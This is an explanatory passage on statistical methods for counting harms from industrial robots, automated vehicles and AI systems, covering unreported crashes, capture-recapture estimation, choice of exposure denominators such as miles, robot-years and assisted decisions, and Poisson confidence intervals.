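Counts of ordinary road crashes depend largely on whether somebody calls the police. For NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, completed in 2010, interviewers collected information on 2,299 crashes, including 697 that were not reported to the police. After weighting the answers, the agency estimated that about 30 percent of crashes go unreported. A similar survey in 1981 produced an estimate of 47 percent.

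Most of the crashes in both surveys caused only property damage, although some unreported crashes caused injuries. Because the 30 percent figure mainly describes property-damage crashes, it would be a poor correction for a count of injury crashes and shouldn't be applied to deaths at all.

People may also forget a minor crash or prefer not to mention it to an interviewer. For its later study of 2019 crash costs, NHTSA used both consumer surveys and observation inside cars, according to Traffic Safety Pulse News' *NHTSA: Traffic crashes cost America $340 billion in 2019*. Observation inside cars does not rely on drivers' memories.

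### Estimating what neither list contains

Adding two lists together can overcount cases, because some may be on both. In Brazil, the health system receives an average of 170,429 reports of work-related injuries and diseases a year and the social security ministry receives 651,341, according to *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports*. The number of recorded cases a year is therefore between 651,341, if the ministry has every case in the health system, and 821,770, if the lists have no cases in common. Finding the number within this range requires matching individual records (record linkage).

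Researchers can also use the overlap to estimate how many cases are on neither list. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, trace it to Carl Georg Johannes Petersen, who estimated the number of plaice in a Danish fjord in the 1890s. In the simplest version, a biologist catches and marks some fish, puts them back, then catches a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

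For injuries, one list takes the place of the first catch and another list the second. Let N be the unknown total, A the number of cases on the first list, B the number on the second, and M the number on both. If being on one list has no effect on the chance of being on the other, the second list should contain the same share of the first list's cases as it does of all cases:

M / A = B / N

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

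N = A × B / M

In an invented example, a compensation insurer recorded 60 robot injuries in a region and a group of hospitals recorded 40. Matching the records shows that 24 injuries are on both lists, so the hospitals recorded 40 percent of the insurer's cases. If they also recorded 40 percent of all robot injuries in the region, their 40 cases imply a total of 100.

| | On the hospital list | Not on the hospital list | Total |
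|---|---|---|---|
| On the insurer's list | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Not on the insurer's list | 16 | 24 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two lists together contain 76 different injuries (24 + 36 + 16), so the estimate implies that another 24 are on neither.

Researchers can rarely check such an estimate, but Norwegian records made it possible. From 2000 to 2003, Norway's labor inspectorate recorded 171 deaths from injuries in land-based work, and the national mortality register recorded 141. Both lists included 98 of the same deaths, so the formula gives a total of 171 × 141 / 98, or 246. The two lists together contained 214 different deaths, which implies that both missed another 32. Gjertsen and colleagues found 32 more deaths when they added the records of the public welfare agency and private insurers.

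The exact match was partly luck, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the estimate ran from 216 to 279, and pairing the inspectorate with the welfare agency gave 265. A few deaths may also be missing from all four registers. Even so, the estimate of 246 was much closer to the truth than the inspectorate's own count, which left out about 30 percent of the deaths in the four registers.

### When the lists depend on each other

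The formula assumes that the lists are independent, which is rarely true of workplace injuries. A worker who doesn't tell a supervisor about an injury will usually appear in neither the employer's log nor the compensation records. In some companies the same person fills in both. An injury on one list is therefore more likely to be on the other, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the estimated total is too low.

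Researchers express this dependence as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent, and 3 means the odds of being on the second list are three times as high for cases on the first list as for other cases. To account for the dependence, researchers multiply the estimated number of cases on neither list by the odds ratio. In the invented example, an odds ratio of 3 raises the number of injuries missing from both lists from 24 to 72, and the total from 100 to 148.

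In either case, the two lists contain 60 and 40 injuries, with 24 in common, so we can't tell from them alone how dependent they are. A third list can help. Gjertsen and colleagues used three of the Norwegian registers to test for dependence and found no significant sign of it, but there were so few deaths that the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the formula's total too high. For example, if a worker's ordinary health insurance pays for treatment, there may be no compensation claim, so an injury on a health insurer's list would be less likely to appear on a compensation insurer's.

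Combining different kinds of injury can also create dependence between lists. Suppose there are 100 severe and 100 minor injuries, and two independent lists each contain 80 percent of the severe ones and 20 percent of the minor ones. Each list has 100 cases, and they share 68 (64 severe and 4 minor). The formula gives 147 instead of 200, because severe injuries tend to be on both lists and minor ones on neither. Applying it separately to severe and minor injuries gives the correct total of 100 for each.

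Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, show how much the assumption of independence matters in real data. They linked the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey to compensation claims in six states for 1998 to 2001, using only injuries serious enough to qualify for lost-wage benefits. The table gives the estimated share of injuries that each source recorded. They adjusted the estimates for age, sex, industry, employer size and type of injury, but this made little difference.

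| State | Claims, odds ratio 1 | Survey, odds ratio 1 | Claims, odds ratio 3 | Survey, odds ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 88% | 53% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 88% | 73% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 67% | 49% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 67% | 58% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 53% | 43% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 57% | 58% |

If the two sources recorded injuries independently, about 69,000 injuries in the six states were in neither. With an odds ratio of 5, the same formula gives about 345,000. Boden and Ozonoff consider positive dependence very likely, so they treat the estimates that assume independence as a minimum for the number of injuries.

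Surveys of workers don't rely on employers, but the Washington survey that Boden and Ozonoff cite can't show which odds ratio is right for serious injuries. Only 52 percent of the injured workers in that survey had filed a compensation claim, far below any of the estimates for the state. But the survey included people who had lost little or no time from work and so had less reason to claim.

### Poor matching and mismatched lists

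The estimate also depends on recognizing when two records describe the same event. If the researchers in the invented example miss four of the 24 matches because of misspelled names or wrong dates, the estimate rises from 100 to 60 × 40 / 20, or 120. False matches lower the estimate.

With good records, matching errors may be a modest problem. In *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, a later study of California, Boden tested the effect of 10 percent more matches. The estimated share of injuries in each source rose by no more than three percentage points. Assuming an odds ratio of 3 had a much larger effect, reducing the share by about 9 points for the survey and 14 to 16 for the claims.

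Boden had access to confidential names, birth dates and employer details, and in Norway every resident has an identification number. Anyone matching published reports of automated vehicle crashes with police reports has much less information, because NHTSA removes the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number.

Both lists must also cover the same kinds of cases. Azaroff and colleagues describe an Ohio study from the 1980s that combined emergency department records with compensation reports. Of 6,173 injuries, 81.2 percent were in the emergency records and 25.5 percent were in the compensation reports, so only about 410 were in both. The capture-recapture formula would give a total of roughly 19,000 injuries. But employers had to file compensation reports only for injuries that caused at least one missed workday, so many injuries treated in emergency departments may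 not have qualified. The small overlap would then be partly due to this rule, and the estimate of 19,000 could be far too high.

The estimates for Michigan have a similar problem. Rosenman and colleagues matched the federal survey with compensation claims and estimated that the survey included only 32 percent of injuries and illnesses that kept people off work for more than a week. The survey samples individual workplaces, but companies with several sites often file claims under one name. A claim from a factory outside the sample can therefore look like an injury the survey missed. Rosenman and colleagues tried to identify the right site from names and addresses. Boden and Ozonoff doubted that the available data allow this, and instead adjusted for the share of each company's staff who worked at sampled sites. When they assumed, as Rosenman and colleagues did, that the two sources record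 injuries independently, their lowest estimate of the share the survey included was 51 percent, in New Mexico. That is well above Michigan's 32 percent, though reporting in Michigan may also be worse.

Rosenman and colleagues also estimated that Michigan has about 869,000 work injuries and illnesses of all kinds each year, compared with an official figure of about 282,000. Their estimate is much less certain, because they assumed that less serious cases were undercounted at the same rate as those causing absences of more than a week.

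Finally, some cases cannot appear on either list. If 30 self-employed robot technicians were also hurt in the invented example, but neither the insurer nor the hospitals recorded injuries to self-employed people, the formula would still give 100. Boden similarly points out that comparing employer-based records cannot recover injuries that employers never hear of.

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for robot injuries, and a good one would be hard to make. Ohio might be a place to start, because researchers could compare its compensation claims with severe injury reports from the same state. But Ohio has only about eight robot claims a year that involve at least eight days off work. If the two lists had 8 and 5 cases, the estimated total would be 20 with two matches and 40 with one. An injury recorded as a "machine" injury in both sources would also be missing from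 both lists of robot injuries.

### Unequal undercounting

If two groups each lose 30 percent of their cases, their recorded rates are too low but the comparison between them is still correct. The comparison becomes biased when one group loses a larger share:

recorded ratio = true ratio × (share of the first group's cases recorded / share of the second group's cases recorded)

The figures for Washington and Minnesota show how large this bias can be. Suppose both states have the same number of workers and 1,000 serious injuries each. Under the estimates that assume independence, compensation records would include 930 of the injuries in Washington and 650 in Minnesota, so Washington would look 43 percent more dangerous. The federal survey would count 550 in Washington and 680 in Minnesota, so Washington would look 19 percent safer.

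Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If drivers failed to report 47 percent of crashes in 1981 and 30 percent in 2010, the police would have heard about 53 of every 100 crashes in the earlier year and 70 in the later one. Recorded crashes would have risen by about a third even if the actual number of crashes had stayed the same. Survey methods may have changed too, so the real effect is uncertain.

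The number of robot-related compensation claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent from 2001 to 2020, according to Suresh and colleagues. Workers may have been injured less often or become less willing to claim. Medical-only claims fell by 48 percent, while claims involving longer absences fell by 61 percent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if workers had only stopped claiming for minor injuries. But employers can avoid lost time by giving injured workers light duties, which would turn some serious claims into medical-only ones.

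Missing records can bias a comparison between automated vehicles and human drivers in either direction. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 8. The robotaxis' sensors detect every crash and the company reports them all, but the police hear about only 70 percent of the human crashes. The records then show 8 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 7 for the humans. The robotaxis' recorded crash rate is 14 percent higher than the human rate, although their true rate is 20 percent lower. The bias could be greater for very light contacts, because a sensor may record a touch that a human driver wouldn't notice or think of as a crash.

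Suppose another fleet has 12 crashes per million miles, but the company decides which ones to report and leaves out half. The records show 6 for the robotaxis and still 7 for the humans. The fleet appears to crash 14 percent less often than human drivers when it actually crashes 20 percent more often. The company might do this without being dishonest, by excluding every crash it considers the other driver's fault, while the police record crashes regardless of fault. A similar bias could arise if a maker of Level 2 cars doesn't hear about many of its customers' crashes.

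## Measuring exposure

Missed cases distort the numerator of a rate. For robots and AI systems, the denominator, exposure, is usually harder to obtain. Researchers can find robot injuries in workers' compensation claims, but few people have had a reason to record how many hours workers spend beside robots.

### What makes a good unit

A unit of exposure must be measurable and cover the same people, places and period as the count, and it should track the opportunity for the harm in question. If it does, doubling the unit while changing nothing else should roughly double the expected number of injuries. If a factory doubles the number of robots behind a locked fence that nobody ever opens, injuries don't increase, so the number of robots is a poor unit for that factory.

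A mismatch between the count and the measure of exposure can cause large errors. Such a mismatch is why OSHA's severe injury rates are probably only about half the true rates.

For robots, the units that best track the danger are also the hardest to measure.

| Unit | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed | Forecasting injuries as companies buy more robots | Treats an idle robot like one that runs three shifts |
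| Workers employed | Comparing robots with other dangers in the same workplace | Includes workers who never go near a robot |
| Robot operating hours | Failures that can happen whenever a robot moves | Ignores whether anybody is close enough to get hurt |
| Hours inside a robot's reach | The danger to a worker who goes in | Hardly anybody records them |

Injury rates per robot and per worker diverge when companies add robots faster than staff. RoboticsTomorrow's *US Robot Density Now More Than Double That of China* (2019) reports that the US car industry had 790 robots per 10,000 employees in 2012 and 1,200 in 2017. Suppose a carmaker with 10,000 workers matched those figures and had 12 robot injuries each year. Its injury rate per worker would be the same in both years, but its rate per 1,000 robots would fall from about 15 to 10.

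The density figures are uncertain. They come from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's worldwide trade body. Its earlier summary, *World Robotics 2013* (2013), gave a very different figure for 2012, of 1,091 robots per 10,000 employees in the US car industry. With that figure, density would have risen by only 10 percent by 2017, instead of 52 percent. The federation had recently revised its employment data for the industry, and another revision may explain the gap. It is safest to take both ends of a trend from the same edition.

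### Deaths per robot

Layne counted seven to nine robot-related deaths in each five-year period from 1998 to 2017. The number of robots grew a great deal over those years, so deaths per robot must have fallen.

A robot-year is one robot in place for one year. Multiplying a typical stock of robots by five gives the robot-years in a five-year period, and dividing the deaths by that figure gives the rate:

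deaths per 100,000 robot-years = deaths / (robots × 5) × 100,000

The United States had 115,283 industrial robots at the end of 2004 and about 219,500 at the end of 2014. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), from the United Nations commission that then compiled the data with the federation, lists 121,937 robots in North America at the end of 2004. Subtracting 4,517 in Canada and 2,137 in Mexico gives the US figure. The 2014 figure is calculated from the Japan Robot Association's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, which reproduces the federation's figures and lists 234,245 US robots at the end of 2015, up 6.7 percent in a year.

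For the other two periods, the available figures cover all of North America. The robot stock was just under 100,000 at the end of 2001, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003), and 184,679 at the end of 2011, according to *World Robotics 2013*.

| Period | Deaths | Robots | Robot-years | Deaths per 100,000 robot-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 9 | 100,000 (North America, end of 2001) | 500,000 | 1.80 |
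| 2008–2012 | 7 | 184,679 (North America, end of 2011) | 923,000 | 0.76 |
| 2003–2007 | 9 | 115,283 (United States, end of 2004) | 576,000 | 1.56 |
| 2013–2017 | 9 | 219,500 (United States, end of 2014) | 1,098,000 | 0.82 |

The table pairs the rates so that the stock figures in each pair cover the same area and come from the same point in their periods. The rate fell by 58 percent in the first pair and 47 percent in the second. With so few deaths, chance alone could change any of these rates substantially, but the rate fell by roughly half in both pairs.

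The weaknesses in the stock figures don't seem large enough to reverse that result. In the first pair, the deaths are from the United States alone, but the robot count includes Canada and Mexico, which had about 5 percent of the North American total in 2003 and 10 percent in 2015. The two areas are easy to confuse, since the 2003 summary gives the same forecast, 131,000 robots in 2005, for both North America and the United States. The four stock figures also come from different editions, and the Japan Robot Association warns that the federation may revise past numbers.

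The number of robots in the United States is also an estimate. Our World in Data notes that Japan measures its stock directly, while the federation estimates the stock in other countries. It mainly adds up past sales and assumes that a robot lasts 12 years. A pilot study suggested that 15 years might be closer, which would raise the world total from about 848,000 to 1,120,000 for 2004 and from 1,235,000 to 1,500,000 for 2012. If American robots followed the same pattern, both rates in the second pair would be lower, and the fall would be about 43 percent instead of 47. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022) discusses this and other limitations of the federation's data, and calculates the depreciation rates that its stock figures imply.

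More seriously, the deaths and the stock cover different machines. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) follows the International Organization for Standardization's definition and counts only manipulators that a user can program in three or more axes. Seven of the 41 deaths that Layne counted involved mobile robots, such as driverless forklifts, which mostly fall outside that definition. Layne doesn't say when those seven deaths occurred. If most were recent, the rate for fixed robots fell by more than the table shows. The federation classes logistics robots as service robots, which it counts separately. The mismatch is likely to grow, because worldwide shipments of professional service robots rose by 24 percent in 2025 to almost 250,000.

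Annual sales would be an even worse denominator than the stock. The International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) reports that US companies installed 34,200 robots in 2024, 9 percent fewer than the year before, but the number in use rose by 3 percent to 393,700. Someone who divided injuries by sales would think exposure had fallen. The next year, installations rose by 11 percent to 38,000, according to the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). But about two-thirds of the 2024 installations had only replaced robots that went out of service, so the stock probably grew by much less than 11 percent.

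An agency could use a rate per robot to estimate how many deaths to expect and decide how many investigators it needs. If the rate from 2013–2017 still applied, 393,700 robots would lead to about three deaths a year, compared with fewer than two a year in that period. This estimate doesn't show whether entering a robot's cell has become safer for a maintenance worker.

### Hours inside a robot's reach

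Most of Layne's cases involved maintenance, which often takes workers into a space that people normally stay out of. Workers are at risk of that kind of death while they are inside, which may be for only a few hours a year.

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, and each needs 40 hours of hands-on maintenance a year. Ten years later it has 2,000 robots, which are more reliable and need only 20 hours each. In both years, workers spend 40,000 hours within the robots' reach and one worker dies. The death rate per robot has halved because each robot needs less maintenance, but the death rate per hour within reach has not changed, so the maintenance work is no safer.

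If the newer robots instead jammed more often and needed 60 hours each, workers would spend 120,000 hours inside, and a single death would mean that the death rate per hour had fallen by two-thirds.

Layne's narratives offer a hint about which is closer to the truth. Deaths whose narratives mention maintenance doubled from 1992–2004 to 2005–2017, so they may have roughly kept pace with the number of robots, while other deaths fell from 11 to 6. That would fit if protection improved for people working near robots but changed little for those who repair them. But the later narratives are also fuller, which could produce the same pattern.

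Measuring exposure in operating hours instead of number of robots would solve part of the problem. The period with only seven deaths, 2008–2012, includes a deep recession in which car plants cut shifts. The federation's estimate of the worldwide stock of robots fell by only about 1 percent in 2009, because it includes idle robots. A drop in deaths during a recession may therefore reflect robots running less. But operating hours would be a poor unit for maintenance deaths, since nobody has a reason to go near a robot that runs for months without a fault.

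No US agency seems to publish the hours robots run or the hours workers spend inside the safety fences. Companies could collect both, since a robot's controller can log its running time and a safety gate can log each opening. Gate records would miss anyone who climbed over the fence, and those workers may be in the most danger. Even so, records from a few dozen plants would show whether workers' hours inside the fence are rising or falling per robot, which is the main thing missing from the death rates above.

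### The fall in Ohio claims

Robot-related compensation claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent from 2001 to 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the decline may be partly due to robot safety standards published in 2006 and 2011, and to guidance from 2012 and 2016 on robots that work close to people. However, they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all the employers.

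The fall in claims doesn't show how much the danger changed without a measure of exposure. The US robot stock roughly tripled between 2001 and 2018. If Ohio's insured companies added robots at the national pace, claims per robot fell by more than 80 percent. If the number of people working around robots at those companies shrank by 30 percent, claims per worker fell by only 30 percent. If companies that did half of the robot work had switched to insuring themselves, claims would have halved with no change in safety.

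The percentage decline also depends on which years are compared. In manufacturing, claims fell 66 percent, from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but 2020 was the first year of the Covid pandemic, when many factories closed for weeks. Yearly totals for all industries ranged from 29 to 90, so a different final year could give a noticeably different percentage. Suresh and colleagues also tested the trend across all 20 years and found it highly significant, so the decline is not just a product of the last year. Their test shows that claims fell, but it doesn't show whether the risk fell.

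Temporary workers complicate calculating injury rates by industry. Claims in the service sector rose from six to eight, too small a change to mean much. Of the 158 service claims over the whole period, 114 came from temporary staffing agencies, and 98 of those involved people working in manufacturing. When a factory replaces its own staff with agency workers, the agency workers' injuries count as service claims instead of manufacturing claims. Dividing service claims by all service workers would then include factory injuries in the rate for a workforce that mostly doesn't work around robots.

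The standards may well have helped, since they require employers to assess risks before installing a robot. A fairer test would compare robot claims with claims for other factory machines at the same employers. If robot claims fell much faster, changes in staffing, insurance and willingness to claim would be less likely explanations, because they should affect both kinds of claim. The comparison would still need an estimate of how many robots and other machines the employers had.

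### Miles, trips and hours

The usual unit of exposure for vehicles is the mile. It works well for many crashes because each additional mile brings more junctions, more traffic and more chances for a mistake. Miles are also easy to measure, since every car has an odometer.

Crash rates per mile and per hour can rank two fleets in opposite order if the fleets travel at different speeds. Suppose one fleet drives a million miles on freeways at 60 mph and has two crashes, while another drives a million miles in a city at 15 mph and has five. Per mile, the city fleet crashes two and a half times as often. But it spends four times as long on the road, so it has 7.5 crashes per 100,000 hours, compared with 12 for the freeway fleet. The rate per mile is more useful to a passenger who has to cover a certain distance, and the rate per hour to a safety operator who sits in the car for an eight-hour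 shift.

The number of trips is a good measure of exposure to harms that occur at the start or end of a ride, such as a passenger opening a door into a cyclist. A robotaxi that makes many short trips has more occasions for such harms than one that covers the same distance in a few long trips.

Robotaxis also drive some miles empty, on their way to a passenger or a depot. An empty car can still hit a pedestrian, so injuries to people outside the car should be divided by all the miles it drives. For injuries to riders, the right denominator is the miles driven with riders on board. If a fleet drives 10 million miles, 4 million of them empty, and 12 riders get hurt, the correct rate for riders is 2 injuries per million miles. Using all the miles would give 1.2, which understates the rate by 40 percent.

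### Road type and time of day

The risk of harm per mile differs between freeways and city streets. Freeways normally have no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so crashes there are generally less frequent per mile, though high speeds can make them severe. Many drivers use Level 2 systems mainly on freeways, so a simple comparison with all driving makes these systems look safer than they are.

In an invented example, cars crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million miles on other roads, whether or not driver assistance is on. Drivers do 90 percent of their assisted miles on freeways but only 30 percent of their unassisted miles. The table shows the resulting crash rates.

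| | Share of miles on freeways | Crashes per million miles, all roads |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance on | 90% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 |
| Driver assistance off | 30% | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 |

The assisted miles appear 58 percent safer even though the system makes no difference on either kind of road. Comparing a robotaxi fleet that stays on busy city streets with drivers on all roads would produce the opposite error, making the fleet look less safe than it is.

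Time of day has a similar effect. Late at night the roads are emptier, but it is dark and more of the other drivers are drunk or tired. The rear-end crash in Atlanta, for example, happened at 3:46 a.m. A robotaxi fleet that runs through the night faces a different mix of dangers than a commuter's car, even on the same streets. Mileage is therefore much more useful when a company breaks it down by road type, place and hour.

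### Who publishes mileage

NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report mileage. *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, an NHTSA document supporting the 2026 request to continue the program, divides the work of complying into seven parts. Five are filing or updating crash reports, and the other two are training staff and setting up an account.

The 2025 amendment also removed a small clue about exposure by ending the requirement that companies file a report confirming any month with no new or updated crashes. A month without reports could mean that a company drove a million miles without a reportable crash or that it didn't drive its cars at all.

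NHTSA expects 43 companies to submit an average of 86 Level 2 reports each per year, but notes that the numbers will vary with how much people use each company's system on public roads. A company with 200 reports could therefore have a safer system than one with 20, but the order's data aren't enough to tell.

Some mileage figures are available elsewhere. Waymo has regularly published the miles its cars drive without a human driver, with separate figures for its main cities. California has required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report their mileage, which gives outsiders figures for several companies, but only in that state. Researchers can roughly match crashes to miles for fleets like these, but the companies supply both the crash reports and the mileage, so outsiders have little means of checking either.

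Much less is known about Level 2 systems. Measuring their exposure requires the number of miles driven with the system on, which only the manufacturer can know, and only if its cars send back that information. Tesla has published figures for miles driven with its driver assistance on. General Motors and Ford have announced running totals of hands-free miles, but a running total can't serve as the denominator for one year's crashes unless the company also gives the total at the start of that year. No public source seems to give the miles driven with these systems on for all manufacturers, by year and type of road.

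The number of cars with a Level 2 feature is a poor substitute for the miles driven with it engaged, because one owner may use it every day on a long commute and another may have tried it once. If drivers of one brand use their system for 40 percent of their miles and drivers of another for 10 percent, equal numbers of crashes per car would mean that the second brand has four times as many crashes per engaged mile.

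Even exact figures for engaged miles would not quite match NHTSA's crash count, because the order includes crashes up to 30 seconds after a system switches off. Counting those crashes but not the miles driven in those 30 seconds would make the crash rate look too high, especially since drivers often take over when the road becomes difficult. Manufacturers could fix the mismatch by including those miles.

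### Santoro's argument about AI counts

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that counts of AI harms generally lack a denominator and therefore can't be interpreted. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more failures, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. These explanations call for very different policies, and a count alone isn't enough to tell which is correct. Santoro advises a project that is trying to classify types of AI incident by how often they cause harm and how widely people use the systems.

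A denominator would show whether harm had grown faster than use, but better reporting could raise the rate just as it raises the count. To distinguish more harm from better reporting, researchers would also need an estimate of the undercount. A count without a denominator can still serve as an early warning, as NHTSA's does.

Santoro calls automated vehicles "the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist". He says crash reporting rules, vehicle registrations and data sent from cars let regulators see both crashes and exposure, and so compare rates between companies, places and periods.

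The records are good enough to calculate a crash rate per mile only for some robotaxi fleets. NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Registrations show how many cars exist, but not how far they went or whether the automation was on. Data sent from the cars could show how many miles they drove with the automation on, but the data belong to the companies, and many cars send little or nothing. A regulator relying on public records can't calculate a sound rate for most manufacturers' Level 2 systems. The crash count is also less straightforward than Santoro suggests, since manufacturers report only the crashes they hear about.

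Santoro is still right that exposure is easier to measure for vehicles than for most other uses of AI. People broadly agree that miles are a sensible unit, but companies need to disclose them with enough detail about the roads. Disclosure is also a problem in Santoro's hiring example. Nearly all of the largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but the number of companies is a poor measure of exposure. A better measure is the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which employers and software vendors don't have to disclose.

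Exposure is harder to measure for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). Santoro lists three possible measures: the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, and the number of situations in which one could do harm. The best choice depends on the harm. For voice-cloning fraud, the number of calls that use a cloned voice might work. For a fake video of a politician, the number of viewers seems better, because a single file can reach millions of people. Anyone writing a disclosure rule for deepfakes would first have to decide what to count.

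### Units for medical AI

Santoro considers medicine the most consequential case. AI systems already influence diagnosis, triage (deciding which patients need care first) and treatment, and hospitals already track harm to patients. But no major regulator has set out a method for turning counts of that harm into rates. Santoro compares three possible denominators: every model output, every AI-assisted clinical decision, and every patient encounter in which an AI system was active.

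The choice of exposure measure can greatly change the rate. Suppose a hospital uses AI systems while treating 1,000 patients. Each stay produces 200 model outputs and five recommendations that a clinician acts on or rejects. Ten patients suffer harm that might involve the AI.

| Unit | Exposure | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 200,000 | 5 per 100,000 |
| Assisted decision | 5,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
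| Patient encounter | 1,000 | 10 per 1,000 |

Model outputs include every prediction, risk score and warning, whether or not anybody sees it. Counting them covers all of the system's activity, but nobody sees most of them, and Santoro points out that hospital records can't be used to trace a patient's outcome to a particular output. The count is also easy to inflate. If a hospital updates its risk scores every half hour instead of every hour, the number of scores doubles and the rate of harm per score halves, with no benefit to any patient.

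An assisted decision occurs when the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. This unit comes closest to the moment when AI affects care. Most electronic health records don't mark these decisions, but Santoro thinks better logging could solve that. The unit also leaves out failures to recommend anything, a weakness Santoro doesn't discuss. If a system misses a tumor on a scan and raises no alert, no assisted decision occurs, so the harm has no matching exposure. For systems that search for disease, the number of scans or patients checked would be a better unit.

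Patient encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing records, but counting them gives equal weight to a visit in which AI helped schedule an appointment and one in which it guided the diagnosis. A hospital could lower its rate by switching on a harmless tool for thousands of routine visits. Encounters are most useful for tracking one hospital over a period when its use of AI hardly changes.

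Santoro adds that each unit implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output points to the model and its developer, a rate per decision points to how clinicians use the model, and a rate per encounter points to the hospital that installed it. None of the rates can show that AI caused the harm, because some patients would have been harmed anyway. Showing that requires comparing these patients with similar patients whose care did not involve AI.

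Santoro also wants hospitals to break down the denominator by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, for much the same reason as separating freeway miles from city miles. Suppose a system causes one harm per 1,000 decisions overall. The rate could be 0.5 for four-fifths of the patients and 3 for the remaining fifth, six times as high. The hospital could not see this from the number of harms in each group unless it also knew how many decisions the system made for each.

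## Calculating a rate and comparing it with human drivers

Calculating the rate is simple: divide the count by a matching measure of exposure. It is harder to judge how much of the result is due to chance and to find a rate for human drivers measured in the same way.

### How much of a small count is luck

Layne's search found 41 robot deaths, but that count still needs a margin of error when it is used to estimate the underlying risk. If the same factories ran for another 26 years under the same conditions, the total would almost certainly differ, because luck partly determines whether a moving arm kills a worker or misses by an inch.

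Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average number per period is μ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With an average of two deaths a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. The chance of four or more is also about 14 percent, so a jump from zero deaths to four doesn't have to mean that anything has changed.

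Solving this formula for the average gives the exact 95 percent interval for a count. For 41 deaths, the lower limit is 29.4, the average at which 41 or more deaths would have a 2.5 percent chance. The upper limit is 55.6, the average at which 41 or fewer would have a 2.5 percent chance. The data therefore fit any underlying average from about 29 to 56 deaths per 26 years. As a quick check, adding and subtracting twice the square root of the count gives 28 to 54.

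The same reasoning applies to the fall in deaths per robot. In the first pair of periods compared earlier, there were nine deaths in 500,000 robot-years and then seven in 923,000. If the rate had stayed the same, nine or more of the 16 deaths would have occurred in the earlier period about 7 percent of the time. For the second pair, the figure is 13 percent. Neither fall is convincing alone, but with constant rates a combined drop at least this large would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so the rate per robot probably fell.

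### Zero deaths and the rule of three

The true rate can also be above zero when no events have been recorded. With no events, the formula reduces to P(0) = e^(−μ). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives μ = −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996, the highest average that still has at least a 5 percent chance of producing no events. Rounding this to 3 gives the rule of three, which says that after zero events, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by the exposure.

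In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For the upper limit to be no higher than that, a fleet needs

3 / 1.09 × 100 million = 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need about 12.5 years. Tighter questions, such as whether the cars are slightly safer than people, need far more driving, in some cases hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

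Waymo has since driven about that far. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that it had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Waymo reports 271.3 million through June 2026 on its Safety Impact page. At the average pace between those dates, it would have passed 275 million in July. But Waymo covered most of this distance while carrying paying passengers, so the conclusion about testing before release still holds.

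The 275 million also assumes no deaths. With one death the same test needs about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million.

Kalra and Paddock treated a car as if only its mileage were known. By contrast, a contributor to the System Safety mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes work on how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from design and testing. This approach is more realistic, but the result depends heavily on how much confidence the engineers could justify beforehand.

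### What the interval leaves out

Such an interval accounts only for chance variation in the count, and only if the Poisson assumptions hold. One of them, a constant rate, is doubtful for software that changes every few weeks.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 16 Waymo crashes serious enough to report to police in 9.1 million driverless miles in 2023, and 47 in 40.0 million in 2024. The rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. But the confidence intervals overlap (1.0 to 2.8 for 2023 and 0.9 to 1.6 for 2024), so we can't tell from these data whether the newer software was better.

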